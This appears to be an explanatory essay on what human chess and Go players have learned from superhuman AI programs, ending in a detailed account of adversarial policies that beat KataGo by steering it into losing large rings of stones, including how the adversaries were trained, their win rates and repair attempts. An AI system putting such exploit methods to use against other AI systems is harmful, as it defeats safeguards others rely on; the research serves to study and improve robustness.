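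In the second puzzle that Schut and colleagues discuss, White gives up material for space. White's queen makes a quiet move to d2. Five moves later, White pushes a pawn that had been sheltering the white king and lets Black's queen capture it with check. White then gives up a knight for another pawn. In return, White gains space and opens lines when Black is badly placed to respond. Players usually don't move the pawns in front of their king. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster could give good reasons for the queen move, such as protecting a pawn and stopping a black knight from advancing, but still called the later pawn push unnatural.

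The grandmaster had missed both puzzles, which illustrate the same concept. Schut and colleagues don't give a similar account of a concept on which a player failed to improve, so it is hard to tell why some concepts were easier to learn than others.

### A new concept or a new use of old ones?

The two puzzles have nothing obvious in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical opportunities and the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and prevent the opponent's plans. That could describe much of grandmaster chess, and they concede that the exact common thread may not be clear. Readers of the Lichess post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* had the same difficulty. One commenter had hoped for an idea that would make sense immediately, and wondered whether something nobody can put into words is a concept at all.

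Another commenter replied that strong players often choose a move by intuition and can't explain it. The study allows for such knowledge because players had to find better moves, not define the concept. But without a definition, the main evidence that the player learned this particular concept is a score of two out of four.

Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero and people share many concepts but differ in when they apply them. People develop habits about which ideas suit which positions. AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. It also trains to play as well as possible, while human players may try to exploit an opponent who is tired or short of time. People may therefore have good practical reasons to find some of AlphaZero's plans less attractive.

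If this explanation is right, the players were mostly learning a new use of old concepts. They already knew they could provoke a weakness or sacrifice a queen. Schut and colleagues argue that a combination of familiar ideas can still be novel in particular kinds of position, and that any description in words will resemble existing ideas because it has to use existing terms. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim of novelty hard to refute. If resemblance to known ideas never counts against a concept's novelty, the evidence for that novelty comes almost entirely from the indirect comparison with grandmasters' games.

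The players may also have missed AlphaZero's moves because they calculate less well. In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, jk_182 points out that the case for moving the bishop to g5 depends partly on a small difference that matters only several moves later. A player who understands provoking weaknesses could consider the bishop move but reject it because they overlooked the capture that allows the queen sacrifice. There is also a simpler reason to play the move. After the natural bishop move, Black can get a good position by advancing another pawn near the king, but that advance is less effective once the edge pawn is on h6. A player could choose AlphaZero's move for this reason without seeing the sacrifice.

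Poor calculation may explain the low scores before the lesson, but it doesn't explain the gain, since the players are unlikely to have become much better at calculating during the study. AlphaZero's solutions may have taught them which unlikely moves were worth calculating. Researchers could test this by showing players the position after the queen sacrifice and asking who stands better. If the players judged it correctly, they had trouble finding the line, while a wrong judgment would strengthen the case that they lacked some knowledge about such positions.

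### What else could have raised the scores

Schut and colleagues used random positions as a control for the student networks, but they report no similar control for the grandmasters in the main text of the journal article. It is therefore unclear whether the players learned particular concepts or something more general, such as to distrust the natural move.

Schut and colleagues accept that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves, but reply that players at this level do that anyway. However, a set of puzzles whose solutions are often strange gives players a hint that they don't get in a normal game. Suppose every position has four plausible moves and the two most natural ones are always wrong. A player who guessed among all four would solve 25 per cent of the puzzles, and one who had learned to rule out the natural moves would solve 50 per cent.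 This example is invented, but the players' actual scores rose from 25 to 47 per cent, so a very general lesson could in principle account for the whole gain.

Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, the researchers could have added a control without recruiting anyone else, by also testing each player on some of the others' puzzles before and after the lesson. Improvement only on the concepts a player had studied would suggest specific learning, while equal improvement on the others would suggest a general effect. But this would have meant more work for the players, and Schut and colleagues had kept the number of puzzles low because each one took a long time.

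The two sets of puzzles may also have differed in difficulty. Random assignment prevents a consistent bias, but with only four puzzles per concept in each set, one set could easily be harder by chance. Only one player attempted each concept, so a higher score could reflect easier puzzles or better play. If two players studied the same concept and took the sets in opposite orders, any difference in difficulty would tend to cancel out.

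The marking is also a problem, because a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. Players got no credit for finding an equally good alternative, but full credit for choosing AlphaZero's move for an unrelated reason. Agreeing with AlphaZero usually means playing well, since it is far stronger than any grandmaster, but its preferred moves can differ by chance between training runs, as they did for the Berlin defence. Researchers could use another strong engine to measure how much worse the players' rejected answers were.

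The players also wrote down their reasoning, which might show whether they had understood AlphaZero's plans. Schut and colleagues withhold the individual answers for privacy but have published all the puzzles, so other researchers could run a larger study with a control group even though AlphaZero is not public.

Even a clear gain on the puzzles would not show that the players now win more games. Someone solving a puzzle knows there is something to find, but a tournament player has to recognise, under time pressure, when an unusual plan is worth considering. Schut and colleagues did not measure the grandmasters' later results or test whether the gains lasted, and they call the study preliminary and a proof of concept. They would like to let players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which could show the players why their preferred plans fail.

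### The march of the rook's pawn

Chess players had been learning from AlphaZero for years before anyone extracted these concepts. DeepMind had released some of AlphaZero's games, and Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan analysed many more for their 2019 book. According to the chess publisher New in Chess, DeepMind's researchers also ran experiments to test the pair's ideas about why AlphaZero played as it did. The book came out while many of the world's best players were at a tournament in Wijk aan Zee, in the Netherlands.

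One chapter of Sadler and Regan's *Game Changer* is about the march of the rook's pawn, which starts at the edge of the board in front of a rook. White pushes this pawn to h4, h5 and h6, where it takes squares away from Black's king. The benefits of this slow attack may appear only much later in the game.

In *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, Doknjas (2022) stresses that this idea is older than neural-network engines, which rate it much more highly than earlier engines did. He writes that one such attack rose sharply in popularity from 2019 against the Grünfeld, an opening in which the advancing pawn can threaten the bishop that guards Black's king. He also notes that Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, cited AlphaZero as an inspiration for his play in 2019.

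The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta tried to show that AlphaZero caused changes of this kind. In their paper's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), they treat its arrival as a shock from outside the chess world. Because players did not bring it about, a sudden change in their play afterwards is more likely to be its effect. They conclude that at least one player, Carlsen, who has the highest classical rating in history, learned and adopted new ideas from AlphaZero.

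Other engines make the cause harder to identify. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, appeared in 2018, and players could use it to analyse any position. A grandmaster who pushed the rook's pawn in 2019 might have understood the idea from AlphaZero's games or memorised a line from another engine. Researchers could look at positions that arise after a player's preparation ends. If players also pushed the pawn more often there, and scored better when they did, they would probably have learned something more general than a list of moves.

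The blogger at Marginal Revolution accepts that AlphaZero contributed some ideas but doubts that they improved play very much. Besides the rook's pawn, the examples include an occasional queen move into the corner and a better opinion of openings popular in the early twentieth century, such as the Queen's Gambit. The blogger thinks the internet has raised the standard of chess far more, by finding more good players, and doubts that AlphaZero explains much of Carlsen's unbeaten 2019. These estimates are informal, but neither Carlsen's remark nor the popularity of an opening shows how much stronger players became.

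In both the rook's pawn case and the grandmaster study, players seem to have revised their opinion of a familiar idea. In the rook's pawn case, they did so by studying games, without looking inside AlphaZero's network. To find out whether concept extraction adds anything, researchers could give one group of players the prototypes and another group AlphaZero's games with ordinary commentary, allow both the same study time, and test them on new positions.

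The vectors for familiar concepts may be more immediately useful to ordinary players. In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, jk_182 suggests using them to sort positions by theme, so that players could see which kinds of position they handle badly and find more of them to practise.

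## How professional Go players changed after AlphaGo

Chess players took up some of AlphaZero's ideas, but nobody has a good measure of how much better they now play. There is more evidence from Go, because records of professional games go back centuries, a program first beat a top professional on a known date, and later programs can estimate how much each recorded move weakened the player's position.

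Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player captures an enemy stone, or a connected group of them, by occupying every empty point next to it. The aim is to surround more of the board than the opponent. This is easiest in the corners, where the edges of the board already close off two sides, so games usually begin there. Players number the lines from the edge inwards. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) quotes a Go saying that the third line gives territory, the fourth gives influence and the second gives only defeat. Influence is the effect of stones on the empty board around them, which may help in a later fight or eventually turn into territory.

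### Move 37

On 10 March 2016 in Seoul, DeepMind's AlphaGo, playing black against Lee Sedol, made its famous move, a shoulder hit on the fifth line. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. It presses that stone down towards the edge, so the opponent gets territory along the side and the attacker gets influence in the centre. The higher the line, the more territory the attacker gives away. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, says that Go players learn from an early age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line, and that some thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

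*Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) gives an estimate of about one in ten thousand for the chance that a human professional would have played Move 37. The move is interesting only because it was good as well as rare. Rarity alone is weak evidence of an alien idea in Go. With 36 stones on the board, AlphaGo had about 325 points to choose from, and professionals would almost never play on most of them because the moves are bad.

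AlphaGo's win is a poor guide to the quality of move 37, its famous shoulder hit. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, reviewed the game with KataGo, a later superhuman program. KataGo's estimate of AlphaGo's winning chances rose most at move 50, which Lee played, so that move was apparently a mistake. This doesn't count against move 37, because an engine's estimate already assumes a good next move, so even a brilliant move may not raise it. But Lee's apparent mistake may have contributed more to AlphaGo's win than move 37 did.

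Even if the move was as good as people think, there are several possible explanations for it. AlphaGo might give more weight to the centre than people do, it might give less weight to territory on the side, or its search might have found a line of play that worked in this one position. Each explanation implies different moves elsewhere, so a single position can't show which is right. Researchers would need to collect many positions in which AlphaGo chose an unusually high shoulder hit, then test whether people who studied some of them could find the move in others. Professionals explored the idea less formally, experimenting with early moves on the fifth line within months, and Silver now considers it part of Go knowledge. Nobody seems to have measured whether it helped them.

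### An old invasion, played early

Professionals also adopted AlphaGo's use of the 3-3 invasion. The 3-3 point is on the third line from both edges of a corner. White often starts a corner at the 4-4 point, one line further from each edge, which leaves room for Black to invade at 3-3 and take the corner.

Players had long known this invasion but thought it unsuitable for the opening. In the textbook sequence, Black makes the corner safe with extra exchanges of moves that also strengthen White's outside stones. Early in the game, those stones face a nearly empty board, where influence is worth most.

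AlphaGo invaded early and left out the extra exchanges. As Baker and Fan explain, this leaves the corner slightly less secure, but Black can still escape along the side or finish the sequence later, and White gets only moderate influence. By April 2017, at least one professional had tried this in an official game. The following month Ke Jie, then the world's leading player, played at the 3-3 point against AlphaGo on the seventh move of their first game. Viewers in the commentary room gasped, according to The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017).

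A player can state this idea and use it in game after game: players should delay an exchange that makes them safe, because it may help the opponent more. The idea also seems not to be specific to one program. AlphaGo Zero, a successor that trained without any human games, rediscovered many of the standard human corner sequences, and *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that it later came to favour one at the 3-3 point. Silver adds that AlphaGo Zero dropped some of the human sequences for its own versions, which professionals now study. As with the rook's pawn in chess, people already knew the basic move but changed their opinion of when to play it.

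### Seeing the moves and seeing the evaluations

For a year and a half after the match in Seoul, professionals could study AlphaGo's games but could not use it to analyze a position. In October 2017, developers released Leela Zero, a Go program with public code, and study tools soon followed. A player could load a position from their own game and see the program's candidate moves, with the estimated winning chances and likely continuation for each. A player who disagreed could try another move and see how the program would exploit it.

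Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, compared the periods before and after these two events. They collected 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020, and had Leela Zero choose its own move in each position. They then calculated what they call the human-AI gap:

gap = V(position after the AI's move) − V(position after the player's move),

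where V is the AI's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If Leela Zero's move leaves the player with a 52 per cent chance and the player's own move leaves 48.5 per cent, the gap is 3.5 percentage points. That is about the average in the data. The median is only 1.7, so a minority of costly moves accounts for much of the average.

The measure gives the expected results in cases with a known answer. Winners had smaller gaps than losers. A 13-year-old professional later confessed to secretly using a program in one online match. Her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that match, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 matches.

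Professionals' play hardly changed after AlphaGo's moves became public. The gap in quality between their moves and the AI's narrowed markedly only after the release of Leela Zero, and mainly in the first 50 moves of a game. Their play did not visibly improve between moves 51 and 140. Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from seeing the AI's reasoning, not from its actions alone.

South Korean players doing military service served as a comparison group because they had little access to the new programs. Men there must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. The soldiers' gap did not shrink over the same period. After the release of Leela Zero, the players with access improved by 0.278 points per move relative to the soldiers, with a standard error of 0.094. To check whether army life itself was responsible, the researchers compared soldiers with other players before AlphaGo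 and found no clear difference.

For the period when only AlphaGo's moves were public, the same comparison gives an improvement of 0.076 points with a standard error of 0.133. The 95 per cent range runs from an improvement of about 0.34 to a decline of about 0.18, so the estimate isn't reliably different from either zero or 0.278. The soldiers' results are therefore decent evidence that the open programs helped, but much weaker evidence that AlphaGo's moves alone did not. Players may also have needed time to absorb AlphaGo's ideas, in which case some of the later improvement was a delayed effect of its games.

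The word "reasoning" also covers several things that players gained at the same time. AlphaGo had left them a limited set of finished games, while the study tools gave them evaluations, continuations, and the AI's preferred move in any position they chose. An experiment could separate their effects by giving one group of players only the recommended moves for their own positions and another group the evaluations as well.

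There is good reason to expect AI evaluations to matter, because without them players had to judge an opening from a few results and other players' opinions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an eighth move that was increasingly popular around 1990 and had a respectable record. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called it poor, and it soon disappeared from professional play. A player with Leela Zero could have checked his judgment in minutes.

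Players who saw a winning chance and a list of expected moves still had to work out for themselves why one move was better than another. They also saw only what the network and its search produced, whereas Schut and colleagues tried to show the chess grandmasters concepts taken from a network's activations. So we can't infer from the improvement in Go whether the network contained a pattern that people lacked, or whether it used that pattern.

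### Seventy-one years of moves

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines whether players also became more original, using more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. For each move, KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations to find its own best move. The paper's decision quality index is 100 minus the gap in winning chances between the two moves, so a move as good as KataGo's scores 100 and one with winning chances 3 percentage points lower scores 97.

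The study's novelty index measures how early a game departs from all earlier games on record. The study covers the first 60 moves of each game, and the index is 60 minus the number of the first novel move. If an earlier game began with the same nine moves but none began with the same ten, move 10 is the novel move and the index is 60 − 10 = 50. If the novel move is move 6, the index is 54.

Decision quality changed comparatively little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Novelty also jumped, even though the index had been drifting downwards because the growing record of past games makes novelty harder to achieve. Both results control for lasting differences between players, so the arrival of stronger professionals can't easily explain them.

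To connect the two trends, Shin and colleagues fitted the equation

quality = 0.598 × After − 0.608 × Novel + 0.515 × After × Novel + controls.

"After" is 1 for moves played after the arrival of superhuman AI and 0 for earlier ones. "Novel" is 1 for the first move that makes a game differ from all earlier recorded games and 0 for all other moves. The controls are the player and the move number. The table shows how much each kind of move is predicted to differ in quality, in percentage points, from a non-novel move played before superhuman AI.

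| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | 0.598 | +0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | 0.505 | +1.113 |
| Novel minus other | −0.608 | −0.093 | +0.515 |

Before AlphaGo, a professional's move that departed from earlier recorded games lost about 0.6 points more than an ordinary move. After AlphaGo, the difference fell to about 0.09 points. One likely reason is that players could now test new moves at home and discard those the program rated poorly.

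An improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move accumulates over the opening. Each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so by KataGo's estimates a player gains about 18 percentage points against an opponent who has not improved.

The equation gives less support to the idea in the paper's title, that novelty improved decisions. By the definition above, each game has one novel move, or about one in every 60 moves studied. The extra improvement of 0.515 points on those moves adds less than 0.01 to an average improvement of about 0.61, so nearly all of the gain came from other moves. Novelty may have helped indirectly, for example if it led to positions that players handled better, but the regression doesn't test this. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI improved decisions by increasing novelty.

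### Memory or understanding?

Professionals copied programs. *PGD* (2022), an analysis of a large collection of professional games, reports that players' moves matched an AI's choices much more often after 2016, especially in the first 50 moves. If players had simply memorised those choices, their openings would have improved, but they would have learned little about choosing moves in unfamiliar positions.

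Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in five ways. They first removed the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves also improved after 2016, which would not happen if players had only learned to reproduce the best move. But memorising another program's first choice, or KataGo's second choice, would also produce this improvement.

They also found that the quality of moves 21 to 50 rose after AlphaGo. By move 21, 99 per cent of games have reached a position that appears in no earlier recorded game, so nobody can have memorised the whole board. This is their best evidence that players did more than memorise, but it isn't conclusive because much of the early play is local. A player can memorise AlphaGo's treatment of a corner and use it on move 30, even if the rest of the board is new. Choosing the right moment for it takes judgement, but the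 sequence itself may come from memory.

Players also responded better when an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would end. They may also have prepared for the most common departures.

The last two tests changed which moves counted as novel. Games still left the record earlier than before when the researchers counted only novel moves that KataGo would not have chosen. The same was true when they added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the record, dated just before superhuman AI arrived, so that any new sequence players had copied from those games would no longer count as novel. But at 60 moves each, that is only about 10,000 games, a small sample of what professionals could have seen on their own computers.

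Together, the tests make it unlikely that memory explains all of the improvement, but they don't show how much it explains. To find out, researchers could give professionals positions with unusual corner arrangements, where no standard sequence applies, and compare their moves with those of players who had studied without AI. The difference might be modest, since the Korean data show no improvement after move 50, when players can rely least on preparation.

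### An AI as the judge

Both studies by Shin and colleagues use one AI to judge players who trained with similar ones. If these programs overrate the same moves, players who adopt those moves will appear to improve. KataGo has blind spots, and amateurs have beaten it by exploiting one, but these involve unusual positions that rarely arise in professional games. Winning players also have smaller gaps, which suggests that the measure tracks strength. Still, a gain of 0.6 points on KataGo's scale doesn't directly measure how much stronger players became, and results between professionals can't show this if everyone improves together.

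Games against a fixed opponent could measure human progress without relying on an AI's evaluation of individual moves. Lantz's *Go Lives* discusses a recent match in which Shin Jinseo, the strongest human player, faced KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start. Shin lost the first game and won the next two. Three games is a small sample, and there is no comparable match from before AlphaGo, so the result doesn't show how much training with AI has helped him. Repeating such matches every few years against the same version of KataGo would show how much human players improve.

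The 2023 study also lacks a comparison group. The long flat period before 2016 makes a coincidence less likely, but anything else that changed in professional Go around the same time would look like an effect of AI. The soldiers in the Korean study provide a partial comparison group. That study does not establish whether weaker or stronger players gained more. Weaker players no longer depend on strong colleagues for advice, but stronger players may be better at understanding a program's suggestions. *PGD* found that higher-rated players lose less per move, but this measures their level, not how much they improved.

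### Did the change last, and do players now play alike?

In more recent work, Cerioli and colleagues track the style of professional Go up to 2026 by measuring tension, which is how much unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. They use KataGo to predict which player will end up with each point, add a stone at random, and record how the predictions change. Two groups of stones have a strong link if they are close together and the same extra stone tends to affect both. Groups can also have links to disputed areas of the board.

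Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, and it is higher when many groups are strongly linked to each other. If two groups have a link of strength 0.5, the tension is 0.5. If three groups are all linked to each other at that strength, the tension is 1. A player in a tense position has to consider several fights at once, because a move in one changes the others.

Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has since settled above its old level. Cerioli and colleagues argue that players learned this change in style from AI. A general improvement in skill would not explain the increase, because tension falls as players' rank rises, with beginners getting into messy fights all over the board. But the increase began about eight years before any program could beat a top professional. The programs of 2008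 may have had some influence, but something other than superhuman AI probably contributed.

The same study suggests that professionals still struggle later in the game. It counted a loss of three points or more as an error. In games since 2016, while the outcome was still open, professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but their error rate rose to 5 to 10 per cent between moves 80 and 150. This fits the earlier finding that people learned from AI mostly in the opening.

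Professional play might become more uniform if everyone consults the same few programs. Choi and colleagues (2025), cited by Cerioli and colleagues, link AI to both greater knowledge and reduced diversity. Reduced diversity is compatible with the jump in novelty, since players can abandon the old openings and still play alike.

Beheim is more sceptical about the role of AI. He examined 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that superhuman programs disrupted the distribution of openings only modestly and briefly. Diversity had been falling for other reasons. He links the recent decline to a change in who plays whom, from many small groups of players to a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review that draws on this work, places the peak of diversity in the early 1980s and warns against blaming AI for a convergence that had already begun.

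However, Beheim measured openings by their first two moves. Nearly all players begin in the corners, as do the programs, so AI had little to change in those moves. This measure would miss the early 3-3 invasion, which comes later, as on Ke Jie's seventh move. Professionals could therefore have become much more alike in how they play out the corners while their first two moves stayed as varied as before. Counting the different corner sequences they play each year would test this.

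## The simple trap that beats superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the program researchers use to grade professionals' moves, can lose to an opponent that a beginner can beat. The opponent steers KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Most amateurs would see the danger in time. Judging whether a group of stones will survive is one of the first things a Go player learns, so the failure raises doubts about what KataGo's network has learned.

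### Why a ring of stones can die

The empty points next to a group are its liberties. The opponent captures a group by filling all its liberties, and a group is alive if the opponent can never do this. The usual way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, which players call eyes. Suppose a black group has two eyes and White has filled all its other liberties. A white stone in either eye would have no liberties, and it would capture nothing because Black still has the other eye, so White can never fill both eyes.

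A group without two eyes may still survive by connecting to a living group or by capturing some of the stones around it. If it can do neither, it will die once the opponent has filled its liberties, so players count them. If a Black group has six liberties left, White needs six moves to capture it, and Black has five turns in between to try to save it.

In the trap, White starts with a small group inside an area that Black controls. Black surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. White then surrounds the ring from outside and starts filling its liberties. KataGo, as Black, plays elsewhere while they run out. An amateur would notice and either break through White's stones or capture the small group inside, which usually has few liberties of its own.

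*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) analyses a typical game. KataGo, playing Black, estimated its winning chances at above 90 per cent before move 10, and a strong human player would have agreed that Black was well ahead. At move 20 White began a small group that looked dead, and from move 74 White slowly surrounded the black stones around that group. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved those stones, and still won by a huge margin, with a move that someone with a few months' experience of Go might have found. In games like this one, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99 per cent until shortly before its stones are captured, often until the move before.

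### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained the attacking program, which they call an adversary, in much the same way as KataGo. The main difference was that KataGo learned by playing against itself, while the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. Whenever the adversary's tree search came to KataGo's turn, it ran KataGo's network to predict the reply. The researchers needed to be able to run that network on any position, but they didn't need to see its weights.

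A new adversary loses every game to a strong opponent and has little to learn from, so the researchers began training it against early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved. The first adversary exploited passing, which is how players end a game. KataGo passed because it was apparently far ahead, the adversary passed too, and the scoring rules for computer Go gave the adversary the win because KataGo had not yet removed some hopeless stones. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass too early. They then trained a second adversary against the patched version, and this adversary found the ring.

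The second adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 973 of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. A visit is one step of the tree search, and KataGo at that setting is much stronger than any person. Even with ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games. The adversary used only 600 visits per move in all these games. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

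More search helps KataGo, but not enough. The search relies on the network's evaluation of the positions it reaches, so if the capture lies beyond those positions, the search repeats the network's mistake. The adversary seems to have learned to set up the capture further ahead. In games that an early version won against light search, KataGo's last chance to save the game came about six moves before the capture. In games that the final version won against heavy search, it came about eight moves before. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits to find a saving move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

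The adversary is otherwise a terrible player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it. After more than 2,300 public games on the KGS server, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It therefore beats KataGo by exploiting one weakness, not through general skill.

### A trap that people can set

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

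The adversary itself did less well against programs it had not trained on, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. But a program that loses to novices should not win any games at this level, and the adversary was also predicting these opponents' replies with KataGo's network, which made its predictions wrong. Other people have since used the trap against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, so the weakness is not limited to one program.

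Pelrine's results are an unusually clear case of a person learning strategy from a machine. He won nearly every game against programs that even top professionals almost never beat. He learned the method from the game records of an adversary program far weaker than himself at ordinary Go, without anyone extracting a concept from its network. As with the 3-3 invasion, the basic idea was not new. Players already knew that rings could die, but they didn't know that programs misjudge them or that an opponent can bring one about in almost every game. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. The method is useful against programs but should be nearly useless against a competent person.

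### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with rings already on the board, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games, even when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, and it won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

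*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) extends the contest to later versions of KataGo. The table includes the earlier results for comparison.

| KataGo version | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97 per cent |
| May 2023 | Original | No search | 6 per cent |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47 per cent |
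| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65 per cent |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 27 per cent |
| May 2024 | New variant | 4,096 | 75 per cent |
| May 2024 | New variant | 65,536 | 56 per cent |

The adversaries differed in their training and the shape of ring they usually built, so the higher figures for the later versions are not evidence that KataGo got worse. Each repair worked against the attacks it was based on. After KataGo's developers added positions from the adversary that had won 65 per cent of its games, that adversary's win rate fell to 3 per cent. The successful new variant built a larger, more oblong ring. Pelrine copied it and beat the December 2023 version, at 4,096 visits, on his third attempt.

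Tseng and colleagues found another weakness in the December 2023 version. In what they call the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. This adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but did much worse against deeper search.

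To cover more kinds of attack, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. With a modest amount of search, the final KataGo rarely lost to the adversaries it had trained against. But the ninth adversary, which was not part of its training, still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Another new adversary, with less than 5 per cent as much training as its target, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The repeated training made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. Finding the attacks also took about 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them, which limited the number of rounds the researchers could run.

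The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo's developers had just begun to release. There seems to be no published test of the trap on versions from 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear whether KataGo still has the weakness.

### What goes wrong inside the network

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested a cause in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 blog post about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board receives information only from the points next to it. To count a group's liberties, the network might pass a running total from stone to stone. This works on a line of stones, because the total stops at the end, but on a ring the total can keep going round.

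If a ring of 12 stones has four liberties, the running total is 4 after one lap, 8 after two and 12 after three. A network with dozens of layers has room for several laps, so a ring that is nearly dead could look very safe. Avoiding this would require the network to track which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu thinks that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one in 1,000 games, so training does little to teach it. In early 2023, he was more than 70 per cent confident that this explanation was broadly right.

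Experiments with edited positions support part of this account. When Wu broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo evaluated the position correctly. Wang and colleagues changed or moved a stone or two to close or open the ring while keeping the best move and the fate of every group the same, and the network's evaluation often changed dramatically. The closed ring itself therefore seems to cause the error, rather than some other feature of these games.

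Wang and colleagues then compared the network's activations for such pairs of positions. Layer 26 of the network has 256 channels, each a grid of activations with one number for each point on the board. Closing the ring changed two or three of these channels across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the vulnerable network with one that had trained on rings, but not when they changed an irrelevant stone in a position where the ring was already broken.

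These channels therefore carry information related to rings, but nobody has shown that they produce the mistake. The vulnerable and retrained networks already differed by about layer 21, so layer 26 may only reflect an earlier error. Researchers could copy the channels' activations from the open-ring position into the closed-ring one and see whether the evaluation improves. They could also train a probe to read the network's liberty count, which should be too high on rings and correct elsewhere if Wu's theory is right.

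Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution causes this weakness by training a Go program with a transformer, which lets distant parts of the board exchange information within a single layer. The program played at about the level of a top professional, but an adversary trained against it won 78 per cent of games by capturing rings of stones. In one position on an 11 by 11 board, Black was winning, but the program gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. Swapping one stone broke the ring and cut that estimate to 1.7 per cent.

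So convolution can't be the whole explanation, though Wu's point about rare positions may still hold. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. If both sides wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither has a reason to attack it, so their games never include the capture that would correct the error. This would also explain why several programs trained in similar ways share the mistake.

### Strength is not the same as understanding

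KataGo's strength shows that it judges groups correctly in nearly all positions that arise in ordinary games, but not that it has a Go player's concept of a living group. A method that fails only on large rings would also give the right answer in almost every game, so nobody could tell from the results which of the two the network had learned.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* considers whether KataGo almost has the concept, with one or two errors that more training could fix, or has so many errors that a new adversary can always find another. The repairs give some support to both possibilities. Most of the attacks that work reliably use rings, which suggests one large gap. But networks that had learned to defend some rings misjudged others with a different shape or different stones inside, which a person would see as the same problem. If training had taught the networks the general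 concept, these variations should not have mattered.

Tseng and colleagues also found that their transformer lost more often to the adversaries as it got stronger at ordinary Go. This is partly because the adversaries had trained against strong networks and might be poorly suited to exploiting the mistakes of weaker ones. Still, the result is a clear reason not to treat greater playing strength as evidence that such gaps are closing.

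A player who studies with KataGo cannot tell from its confidence whether it has made this kind of mistake. Asking a second program may not help, because Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also misjudge rings. A better check is to change the position in a way that should not matter and see whether the evaluation jumps. Research that relies on KataGo has the same problem. For example, the tension measure that Cerioli and colleagues used depends on KataGo's judgement of which groups will live, although rings are too rare to have affected their averages much. A concept vector for "safe group" taken from KataGo's network might also treat doomed rings as safe, and students who learned the concept from it could still pass a test of ordinary positions.

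### Rare positions and human blind spots

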